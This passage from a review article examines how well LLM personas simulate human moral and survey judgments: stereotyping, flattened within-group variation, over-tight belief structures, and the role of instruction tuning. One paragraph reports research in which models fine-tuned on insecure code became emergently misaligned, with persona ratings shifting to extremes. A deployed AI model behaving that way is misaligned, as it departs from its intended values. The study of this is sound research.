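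With no persona, the models rated the politeness of the emails at 0.38 on average, well below the human average of 0.58. Personas that raised the ratings improved the match (a correlation of 0.75), but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction their group actually differed. The improvement came mainly from correcting a general bias toward low ratings that was unrelated to the group.

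### Base models and instruction tuning

Eleven of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. In the base versions, personas improved the average match for every gender, racial and educational group. The losses for particular groups appeared only in the instruction-tuned versions, so Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effects. But the two versions received the prompt in slightly different formats, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training.

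The base models' gain does not seem to come only from their widely spread probabilities. It was 0.014 on the similarity score, but 0.032 when the researchers counted how often the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one.

Using a base model would still be a poor remedy. With no persona, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than the base models, more than five times the gain base models got from a persona. Larger models were no easier to steer. Size correlated with match quality at 0.85 among the instruction-tuned models, but it was almost uncorrelated with the gain from a persona across all 23 models.

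The problem also persisted when Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the test as an interview in which the persona states its own attributes, a format similar to the one that reduced stereotyping in Lutz and colleagues' work. In the instruction-tuned models, the average effect became negative for all 16 demographic groups, including White people and men.

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had reached similar conclusions after testing nine models on judgments of politeness and offensiveness. Without a persona, most of the models gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Demographic prompts did not consistently improve the match with particular groups and sometimes worsened it. Both papers took their politeness and offensiveness ratings from the same dataset,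 POPQUORN, so their agreement shows that the result holds across models, but not that it holds for other texts and raters.

### Survey answers

A test on the World Values Survey found weak effects but no sign that minorities fared worse. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, predict how American respondents answered 31 questions about values and attitudes in general, such as confidence in the United Nations. Each persona combined up to eight of a respondent's attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

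The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted exactly. Random guessing would get 27.3% right.

| Respondents | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| Black | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| Hispanic | 35.5 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| White | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Women | 37.1 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 40.2 |
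| Men | 36.9 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| Lower education | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Middle education | 35.8 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Higher education | 38.4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

When prompted with up to eight facts about each respondent, Qwen gave seven more correct answers per thousand and Llama gave four fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. Taday Morocho and colleagues found significant declines in only a few subgroups, such as people who had never had a job, although they write that personas significantly worsened performance in many cases.

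With no persona, both models were more accurate for White respondents than for Black ones, and more accurate for people with more education. Personas slightly narrowed these differences. The gap between White and Black respondents fell from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points for Qwen and from 4.3 to 3.4 for Llama. Occhipinti and colleagues found the reverse for offensiveness.

None of the changes in the table is significant, and only 45 respondents had a lower level of education. Because each prompt combined several attributes, the improvement for Black respondents may have come from their age or income rather than their ethnicity. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that personas always harm minorities.

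The most favourable result for demographic prompts comes from a simulation of the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, risk-taking, trust, altruism and reciprocity in 76 countries. The simulation recovered most of the demographic gradients (how these preferences vary with people's demographic traits). Altruism and reciprocity are close to morality, but the survey measured people's own preferences rather than their judgments of right and wrong. The result is also compatible with weak persona effects, because a model that changes its answers only slightly for each persona can still get the direction of a gradient right.

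## Lost variation within each group

Besides misjudging a group's average, models often give its simulated members answers that are far too similar. Researchers have found this in free-text answers too, but it is easier to measure in ratings.

### Moral questionnaires and ratings

In an early measurement, *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times with no persona and compared its scores with those of the 3,902 people in the 19-nation survey. Depending on the moral concern, the variance of people's scores was 43 to 121 times that of the model's, even with the settings that made the model's answers most varied. The standard deviation of people's scores was about 7 to 11 times as large.

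The design made a narrow spread likely. As Abdurahman and colleagues note, it was like asking one participant the same question repeatedly, while the human scores came from 19 countries. The figures therefore don't show how much variation persona prompts would add.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tried this with a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They based their personas on 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey and simulated each persona 30 times with each of two procedures, one that asked for a few answers at a time and one that asked for all of them at once. Of the 27 questions, 19 were moral questions about how justifiable an act is, and eight were about the effects of immigration.

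The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average only 23–24% of the human one. The percentage was far higher on homosexuality. The 23–24% figure also covers the immigration questions, so the figure for the moral questions alone may differ.

A loss of this size removes most dissenters. Suppose people's ratings of an act average 4 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 7% of people rate the act 7 or higher. If the average stays at 4 but the standard deviation falls to 0.5, almost nobody does.

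Personas from newer models also vary too little within each group on policy questions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared people of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two such people chose the same pair of options 3.7–7.6% of the time, compared with 46–47% for two GPT-6-sol personas with the same attributes and 51–93% for two GPT-4.1-mini personas.

### One simulated respondent for each real one

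*Answering the persona, not the person*, by Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès, is the most detailed study of where the variation is lost. They drew 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and built one persona from each of the 14,000 people. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine details of their life such as age, education and health, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 further questions as each persona, and compared the models' answers with the real person's.

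None of the 15 questions is about whether an act is right or wrong. The two closest to moral judgment are about authority: whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, and whether the country most needs loyalty towards its leaders. A question about personal responsibility for reducing climate change also has a moral side. The rest cover trust in other people, political interest and influence, immigration, income differences, worry about climate change, religiosity and life satisfaction.

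For each question, Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression that predicted the answers from the 31 facts, and tested it on respondents excluded from the fitting. They did this separately for the answers from people and from each of the two models. The respondents, facts and method were the same each time, so any difference in predictability must come from how the people and models produced their answers.

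The table splits the variance of the answers into the part the regression could predict from the persona and the part left over. All figures are scaled so that 1 is the variance of people's answers to the same question.

| | Total variance | Explained by the persona | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 15 questions** | | | |
| People | 1 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.255 |
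| GPT-5-mini | 0.615 | 0.468 | 0.147 |
| **Obedience in children** | | | |
| People | 1 | 0.228 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.568 | 1.220 | 0.348 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.494 | 1.217 | 0.278 |
| **Loyalty to leaders** | | | |
| People | 1 | 0.163 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.293 | 0.719 | 0.575 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.209 | 0.834 | 0.375 |
| **Interest in politics** | | | |
| People | 1 | 0.208 | 0.792 |
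| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.226 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.132 | 0.054 | 0.078 |

### Too little spread and too much determined by the persona

These figures distinguish two easily confused failures. A simulation has too little spread when its total variance is below 1. It shows what Suchecki and Florès call over-determination when the persona determines the simulated answers far more strongly than the same demographic facts determine real people's answers.

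Gemini's total variance averages 0.872 of the human value, so a check of the overall spread alone could miss that the persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variance as it does among people. The remaining variation, which includes the disagreement among people with the same profile, has a standard deviation 56% as large as the human one (√(0.255/0.808)). The figure is 43% for GPT-5-mini, which has both too little total variance and too much variance tied to the persona.

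On the two authority questions, the simulated answers vary more than the human ones. On obedience, their total variance is about one and a half times the human variance, but the variance that the profiles don't explain is less than half the human figure. The models exaggerate the differences between people with different profiles and understate disagreement among people with similar ones. Adding random noise to restore the missing disagreement would push the total variance further above the human level.

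Interest in politics shows the opposite combination. Gemini answered "Quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people. The models' answers vary so little that the persona explains less variance in them than in people's answers, when both are measured in human units. It still explains over 40% of each model's own variance, twice the share it explains among people.

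Answers to the obedience question also suggest how over-determination arises. One of the persona's 21 values, "Doing what is told and following rules", accounts for 67% of the variance that the persona explains in GPT-5-mini's answers and 39% in Gemini's, but only 10% in people's. The best predictor of people's answers is the country they live in. Many people who follow rules themselves evidently don't think obedience is the most important thing to teach a child, but the models treat the two attitudes as nearly the same. Suchecki and Florès found similar patterns for other questions that closely resembled a value in the persona.

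Part of this may come from the prompt. Suchecki and Florès always put the values directly before the question. They also asked everything in English and told the models to play "a consumer". Personas with only demographic facts would give the models no such values to rely on, so the exact figures don't carry over to them.

The regression probably understates how far the persona determines the models' answers. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, where the same prompt should nearly always produce the same answer. Almost all of its variation must therefore come from the persona, including most of the 0.255 that the regression could not predict. A more flexible method, which allowed the facts to interact, raised the explained share of each source's own variance by about 2 percentage points for people and 4 for each model.

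### The typical answer and the individual's answer

Suchecki and Florès also tested whether the models answer like a particular person or like the typical person with that profile. They estimated the typical answer with the regression fitted to human data, which predicts, for example, the average answer of 47-year-old Polish women with a given set of values.

| Correlation with | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
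|---|---|---|---|
| The typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| The matched person's own answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The models' answers follow the typical answer more closely than real people's do, but they are poor predictors of the answers given by the person behind the profile. These two results are compatible. If a model's answers are related to a person's only through the typical answer, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their correlations with the typical answer. This gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, both close to the measured values.

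The low correlation with individuals is therefore mostly unavoidable. But a faithful simulation would reproduce how much people with the same profile disagree, even if it could not predict who holds which view.

Both models had general biases, such as portraying people as more interested in politics than they are, and their answers differed from the human average by about half a standard deviation on a typical question. The simulated answers were usually closer to the typical answer than the real person's was only after Suchecki and Florès subtracted these biases. They were then closer in 57% of cases for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5-mini.

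Even then, the models' answers to the authority questions were further from the typical answer than people's were, because the models exaggerated the differences between profiles. For obedience, the average squared distance from the typical answer was 0.77 for people and 1.10 for Gemini, and GPT-5-mini's figure was almost the same as Gemini's. It is therefore fair to say that the models give the typical answer on most of the 15 questions, but not on the two closest to morality.

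### What repeated runs add

If the missing variation were due only to sampling, asking each persona several times would restore it. To test this, Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, at the model's fixed temperature of 1. Each answer came from a separate call that did not include the other answers.

Repeated answers from the same persona had an average variance of 0.098 in human units. Among people, the persona leaves a variance of 0.808 unexplained, so repetition supplies 12% of the missing variation (0.098/0.808). This share was highest for loyalty to leaders, at about 31%, and was about 24% for obedience. Two answers from the same persona were identical 70% of the time.

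The variation that repetition does add also differs in kind from the variation among real people. A real person who departs from the typical view usually has a reason, such as a strict upbringing or a bad experience with the police, and that reason may affect their other answers and last for years. A simulated person who departs from it in one run may well return to it in the next. About two thirds of the 0.147 that the persona left unexplained in GPT-5-mini's answers was this run-to-run variation.

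Human answers also contain noise, because people misread questions or change their minds. Suchecki and Florès had no repeated answers from the same people, so they calculated what different amounts of noise would imply. If 30% of the variance in people's answers were noise, the persona would explain 27% of the remaining variance, compared with 88% for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. Stable differences between people with the same profile would still make up about half of the total human variance (0.808 − 0.30 = 0.51). More than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise to close the gap with GPT-5-mini.

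In a further experiment, the researchers deleted the three facts in the prompt that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. In a faithful simulation, the total variance should stay the same. A prompt with fewer facts could describe a wider range of people, so the answers to each prompt should vary more and make up for the smaller differences between prompts. Instead, the total variance fell from 0.61 to 0.43, and the share of answers on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%.

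Replacing the three values with "not recorded" had nearly the same effect, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause. GPT-5-mini gave more uniform answers when information was missing. This could help explain why simulations with sparse personas, like those of the Singaporeans, have so little spread, although that study used a different model.

### Answers that hang together too tightly

A population can also lose variety in how its members combine their views. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with Americans who took the 2024 General Social Survey. The models answered 52 attitude questions as demographic personas. The questions cover social attitudes in general, so the results apply to moral outlooks only indirectly.

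Barrie and Cerina measured how strongly a person's answers to some questions constrain their answers to others. One of their measures is the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension, such as a scale from liberal to conservative. For two questions whose answers have a correlation of r, that share is

(1 + r)/2

A correlation of 0.2 gives 60%, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 90%. At 0.8, a person's view on one question strongly predicts their view on the other.

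The simulated answers were substantially more constrained than the human ones, meaning that a person's answer to one question was a weaker guide to their other answers than a model's was. The simulated answers followed the main dimension too closely and lacked the secondary patterns that cut across it among people. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the traits in the personas, the constraint fell far more for the models than for people. The models' answers were therefore correlated largely because they all followed from the same few traits.

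The European data agree. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many independent dimensions the 15 questions effectively had, using the formula

(λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one dimension. The result would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The models answered each question in a separate call, so they could not have adjusted their answers to match earlier ones.

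For moral questions, the best evidence is again from Singapore. Lam and colleagues mapped the answers, placing two close together if the same respondents tended to give both. The simulated maps looked little like the human one, even though the simulated averages were moderately accurate. Most of the study's questions were about whether acts are justifiable, so the problem extends beyond politics.

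Bang and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs only weakly constrain each other. A simulation that tied beliefs together too tightly would have too few people who oppose abortion but accept euthanasia, or who value obedience but want more equality. A researcher who wanted to know how people reconcile such views would have hardly anyone to study.

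### Accurate subgroup averages with the wrong differences inside

A group such as women contains smaller subgroups, such as young married women and older widows. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models get the differences between these subgroups right. The study divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 narrow cells by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models with about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. The four questions covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, none of which is a moral judgment.

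The study scored each simulation from 0 to 1 in three ways. Accuracy is how closely the simulated answers match the real ones in an average cell. Adaptability is whether the cells differ from each other by the right amount. Structure is whether the right cells differ, so that cells with similar answers in the survey also have similar answers in the simulation. The overall score is

(accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

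Multiplying the scores for accuracy, structure and adaptability keeps a good score on one from hiding a failure on another. The median accuracy score was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Even with perfect adaptability, these two values would give an overall score of only 0.37.

The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that gave every cell the same average distribution of answers was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests.

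For happiness, the simulated averages for broader groups, such as women or people of one age group, were close to the real ones (median similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.93). But a good match on the average only weakly predicted a good overall score within the group (correlations between 0.26 and 0.43), so a model could get women's average happiness right and still be wrong about which women are happier. Structure was the weakest of the three components in 4,097 of 4,440 subgroup results.

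This failure differs from the one in the European data because the study compared narrow cells rather than individuals. The models misplaced variation as well as losing it. In 43 of 52 tests, models with no extra training on survey data made the cells too similar, and in the other nine they made them too different. Only one of those nine tests had a structure correlation above 0.1, so the additional differences were mostly between the wrong cells.

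### False certainty about moral disagreement

Lost variation can make a weak difference in moral judgments look conclusive, even when the simulated gap between groups is accurate. Suppose two groups differ by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.9 within each. With 50 people per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.9 × √(2/50) = 0.18. The gap is only 1.1 standard errors, so a careful researcher would draw no conclusion from it.

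If a simulation shrinks the standard deviation to 0.4, the standard error falls to 0.08, and the same gap between groups becomes 2.5 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of significance. GPT-5-mini loses about this much variation among people with the same profile. The simulated groups also overlap less, so group membership seems to predict a person's morals better than it does.

The error carries over to studies of real people if researchers use simulated data to plan them. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × (standard deviation/gap)² people, which is 324 with the human figures and 64 with the simulated ones. A study with 64 people per group would detect the real gap only about a quarter of the time, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the groups agree.

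In practice, models often get the gap between groups wrong as well. Chen and colleagues found that the four models they tested widened gaps between groups two- to fourfold. On the World Values Survey questions, some of which ask whether acts are justifiable, the models produced divisions that real people do not have in up to 41% of cases. In the most extreme example they highlight, which is not a moral one, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. The more capable models exaggerated the effect of group membership on answers at least as much as the smallest one did.

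This loss most affects studies of disagreement within a group. Suppose a researcher wants to know why some Catholics accept assisted dying and others reject it. A real Catholic's view may depend on a parent's last illness or a job in a hospital, which the survey may never have recorded. Almost every stable difference between simulated Catholics comes from the facts in the prompt, so the researcher who analyzes their answers will mostly find the effects of those facts.

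## Why a group label calls up a typical member

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a model given a group label answers like a stereotype of the group. People outside the group write much of the text that names it. Training may reward the most likely answer, and instruction tuning may narrow the range of answers. The label itself may also suggest that identity matters to the question.

Instruction tuning is the only explanation with direct support, which comes from comparisons of models at different training stages. Experiments on the training objective provide evidence against the idea that it favours the most likely answer. The explanations based on text written by outsiders and on the label are still conjectures with some indirect support.

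### Text by outsiders

People rarely state their race or gender when they write online, so a phrase such as "a Black woman" appears more often in text about Black women than in text whose author uses it to describe herself. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model prompted with this phrase will imitate what outsiders think a Black woman would say.

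They tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities covering race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) also gave 100 answers each when instructed to "Speak from the perspective of" a person with that identity "living in America".

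All answers were free text. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two were about political topics, such as immigration or healthcare, where people's answers depend most on that kind of identity. Other tasks were to explain whether a message was toxic and to rephrase gloomy messages positively. None of the questions was a moral dilemma.

To compare the answers, the researchers deleted words that named the identity and converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model answer, they found the closest answer by a group member and the closest by an outsider, then tested which was nearer on average. Five other measures compared all pairs of answers, the words used, or the positions of the answers on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per question.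 The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to outsiders, for the groups that Wang and colleagues single out.

| Persona | Life in the group (of 24) | Political topics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

If the models were equally close to members and outsiders, a test at the 5% level would find them closer to outsiders in about one in 40 comparisons by chance. These counts are far higher, although the six measures overlap, so their results aren't independent.

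Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, while others often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. For example, when GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not see the crowds at the border. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure who wrote the training text about each group.

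The test found no consistent effect for Black people, Asian people, men or the two older generations. For many identities, members and outsiders gave such similar answers that the test had little to detect. Their answers differed more clearly for Black people, so the lack of a consistent effect there is harder to explain this way. The toxicity and rephrasing tasks showed no effect for any group. Answering a moral questionnaire is more like rating a message than writing about one's life, so the effects found for other groups may not extend to moral ratings.

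Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that a model had probably written eight of the outsiders' answers about women but none of the women's own. For non-binary people, the figures were six and two. A few such answers could distort the measures based on the closest match, because a model's answer may well be closest to another model's answer. The measures that average over all pairs would be less affected.

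Copying outsiders can't be the whole explanation, because models often go further than people do. The four models' answers differed more between identities than even the outsiders' imitations did. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) likewise found more racial stereotypes in portrayals by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in those people wrote from the same prompts.

The evidence on moral concerns also fits poorly. Outsiders tend to portray Republicans as callous, but the models that Jeoung and colleagues tested did not. People also stereotype their own political side.

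### Names in place of labels

If the problem is who wrote the text, names should help, because online text often carries its author's name. Wang and colleagues replaced the labels for Black and White men and women with two names for each group, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man. On the questions about politics and life in the group, names often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of group members, but a gap remained. Exceptions included Black men in Llama 2, and names helped less for White men and women.

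The prompts with names also changed the wording, telling the model to "speak exactly like" the person. A name may also suggest a social class or a generation, so the improvement doesn't have to come from text by Black authors. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, names reduced stereotyping but did little to bring survey answers closer to the group's. Names also can't help with non-binary personas, which had the least varied and most stereotyped self-descriptions in those tests, because a name does not reveal that someone is non-binary.

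### Does training reward the likeliest answer?

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than the members' answers on every question and for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points. Answers that models wrote as non-binary people repeatedly described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they", a complication that the models' answers did not include.

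Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4 did not solve this. At 1.4 the text became incoherent. The count of unusual words and phrases reached the human level, but the three measures based on meaning or on the five-point scale still fell short.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises when a model learns to predict text. They argue that it rewards a model for producing the likelier answer. But this is not quite how cross-entropy works. Suppose 65% of a group call an act wrong and 35% call it acceptable. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of q has an average loss of

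L(q) = −0.65 ln q − 0.35 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the group's. It is 0.65 at q = 0.65 and 1.62 at q = 0.99, so a model that always gives the majority answer has a much higher loss.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether this holds in practice. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question agree, and divided the model's probability by the human one. In the example, two people agree with a probability of 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and two answers from a model with q = 0.99 agree with a probability of 0.98, so the ratio is 1.8.

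Researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three surveys, including the World Values Survey, and three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They then trained the models further on real survey answers, with the usual cross-entropy loss. With enough answers, the median ratios of all four came close to 1. In separate experiments with artificial languages, models trained on limited data sometimes varied too little and sometimes too much.

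The objective therefore doesn't force a model to reduce a group to a typical member. Ordinary training text could still have that effect, because a model can learn the right distribution of a group's views only from text that reflects it, and ordinary text contains few representative samples of what the group's members think.

### What instruction tuning changes

The best evidence comes from models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared four stages of one model on 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's age, gender, country, religion and general values. Two questions ask how justifiable an act is, but the results combine all six.

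| Stage | Standard deviation relative to people | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example replies | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning (final Tulu 3 model) | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Training on example replies removed half of the spread in the model's answers and barely improved accuracy, and the later stages did not restore the spread. Some of the lost variation was unrealistic, because the base model varied more than people do and made larger errors on average. But its distribution of answers was still closer to the human one than any later stage's was. The base model received the question as plain text and the others received it as a chat, so the format may explain some of the difference.

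*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 questions about economic opinions, for groups such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their human size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups differed most. This result links caricature directly to instruction tuning, though for economic opinions rather than moral judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models similarly linked losses in particular groups to tuning.

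Flattening and caricature may be partly the same process. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another approve of an act. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, the gap grows from 20 points to 100 and disagreement within each group disappears. If instead 60% and 80% approve, both groups become unanimous and the 20-point gap vanishes. A tendency to favour the majority could produce both the exaggerated and the missing gaps in simulated moral judgments.

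Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show mathematically how training on human preferences can create such a tendency. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train the model towards the preferred ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If a share p of the raters prefers one of two replies that were equally likely before, the model that best meets this objective gives that reply a probability of

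p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

Here β is the strength of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, a preference of 80% becomes a probability of 99.9999%. Small majorities also grow, so if 55% of raters prefer the answer "wrong" from a conservative persona and 45% prefer it from a progressive one, the probabilities of that answer become 88% and 12%.

This proof describes an ideal endpoint, which actual training may not reach. It also can't explain Ziaei's result, where the spread disappeared before the preference stage and recovered slightly during it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of meaning in replies from Olmo 3, an open model with several published training paths, across 15 tasks without personas. On one path, training on example replies from just two other models removed 62% of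 the variety, and preference training removed only another 4%. On a path with more varied examples, the losses were 38% and 23%. The amount of variety lost at each stage therefore seems to depend on the training data, which could reconcile the proof with Ziaei's result.

### Stability and sensitivity in role-play

Costa and colleagues' role-play benchmark, published in November 2025, uses the MFQ to compare 15 finished models rather than stages of training. It scores each model on robustness and susceptibility. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a model's ratings when it answers the same question repeatedly under the same persona. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings on a question, averaged over the 30 questions.

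| | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value divided by lowest | 33 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation across models, as a share of the mean | 152% | 13% |
| Variance between models explained by model family | 96% (on a log scale) | 54% |

Claude models were by far the most robust, while the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models were the least. Model size had no systematic effect on robustness. Because companies tune their models differently after the initial training, Costa and colleagues infer that this tuning mainly determines robustness. They attribute susceptibility to the initial stage, called pretraining, because companies train on similar text and their models respond to personas to a similar extent.

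The inference about susceptibility is weak because the benchmark includes no base models, and companies could produce similar susceptibility by tuning their models in similar ways. The 54% in the table also does not clearly show that family has no effect. With 15 models in six families, chance alone would give about 36% on average, so the sample is too small to distinguish a moderate family effect from none.

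Further training can change susceptibility. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, two of the same researchers, Costa and Vicente (2026), trained four models on computer code with security flaws and repeated the test. Susceptibility rose by 37–112%, as the personas gave more answers at the ends of the scale. Robustness fell by 66–88%, and training on secure code also lowered it, by 60% on average. The training on flawed code was deliberately harmful, so the experiment doesn't show what ordinary instruction tuning does to susceptibility. The doubled group gaps in Grief-Albert and colleagues' tuned models suggest that instruction tuning can matter a great deal, at least for economic opinions. The benchmark has no human answers for its 100 characters, so high susceptibility doesn't show that the personas are accurate.

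### The label as a hint

In conversation, people mention someone's race or religion mainly when it is relevant. A model trained on such text may therefore treat "You are a Black woman" as a hint that race and gender should shape the answer, even when the question concerns neither. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists a related mistake, treating identities as fixed essences, among the fallacies behind replacing human participants with models. The paper argues this on conceptual grounds and does not test it.

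When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet, it opened with phrases such as "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. Demographic labels weren't needed to get varied answers to questions like this one. In most of the models, short random descriptions, such as someone who has a cat named George, produced the widest range.

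When the researchers told the models that being a Black woman was "only one part of your identity" and asked where they liked to go on holiday, the answers were much the same as without the reminder. This test is very limited because it covered only one identity and one harmless question, but it gives no reason to expect that a reminder will cancel the label's effect.

A label may also displace other information. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), a model wrote persona descriptions from people's survey answers, with or without their demographics. When demographics were included, the descriptions typically opened by listing them and seemed to reflect less of how the person had answered. This observation comes from the researchers' reading of the descriptions, so it is only suggestive. It fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that models give too much weight to a few cues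 in a profile. Under Jeoung and colleagues' representativeness ratio, the traits a label might bring to mind are those that distinguish the group from others.

Researchers have not yet separated this explanation from the one about outsiders' text. Replacing a label with a name removes the explicit hint and also moves the prompt closer to text that members wrote, so both explanations predict the improvement for Black personas.

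But the hint cannot explain all of the lost variation in moral judgments. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them rate the 131 everyday disputes from Liu and colleagues' study. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings, so the models were not grouping personas by politics. Yet one model, Qwen3-4B, gave every persona the same rating on 17 of the disputes.

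## What richer personas and calibration can repair

A group label gives the model the same short description of every member, so one remedy is to describe each simulated person in more detail, and another is to correct the answers afterwards with human data. Simpler changes have had limited success. Jeoung and colleagues lowered one measure of stereotyping with warnings and revision prompts, and Wang and colleagues found that names and higher temperatures only partly helped.

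Many of the more ambitious remedies use real answers from the people they simulate. Anyone who has those answers could also use them directly, so the test of each remedy is what it predicts beyond them.

### Personas that depart from the party line

In November 2026, Bang and colleagues proposed a remedy called Latent-Predisposition Personas. They tested it on three surveys of American political and social attitudes: 14 policy questions on topics such as climate and taxes, 12 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), and five questions on federal spending. Some of the GSS questions concern abortion and sexual morality, but the results combine them with questions about crime, poverty and free speech.

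With ordinary demographic personas, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among people, depending on the survey and model. Opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people. GPT-6.1-Sol was more extreme on every measure than the two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent, while the open models answered each question separately. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that more capable models exaggerate more.

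The weak links that Converse described between people's political beliefs are stronger among the politically engaged. Bang and colleagues built this pattern into the personas by adding three randomly drawn traits to each demographic profile:

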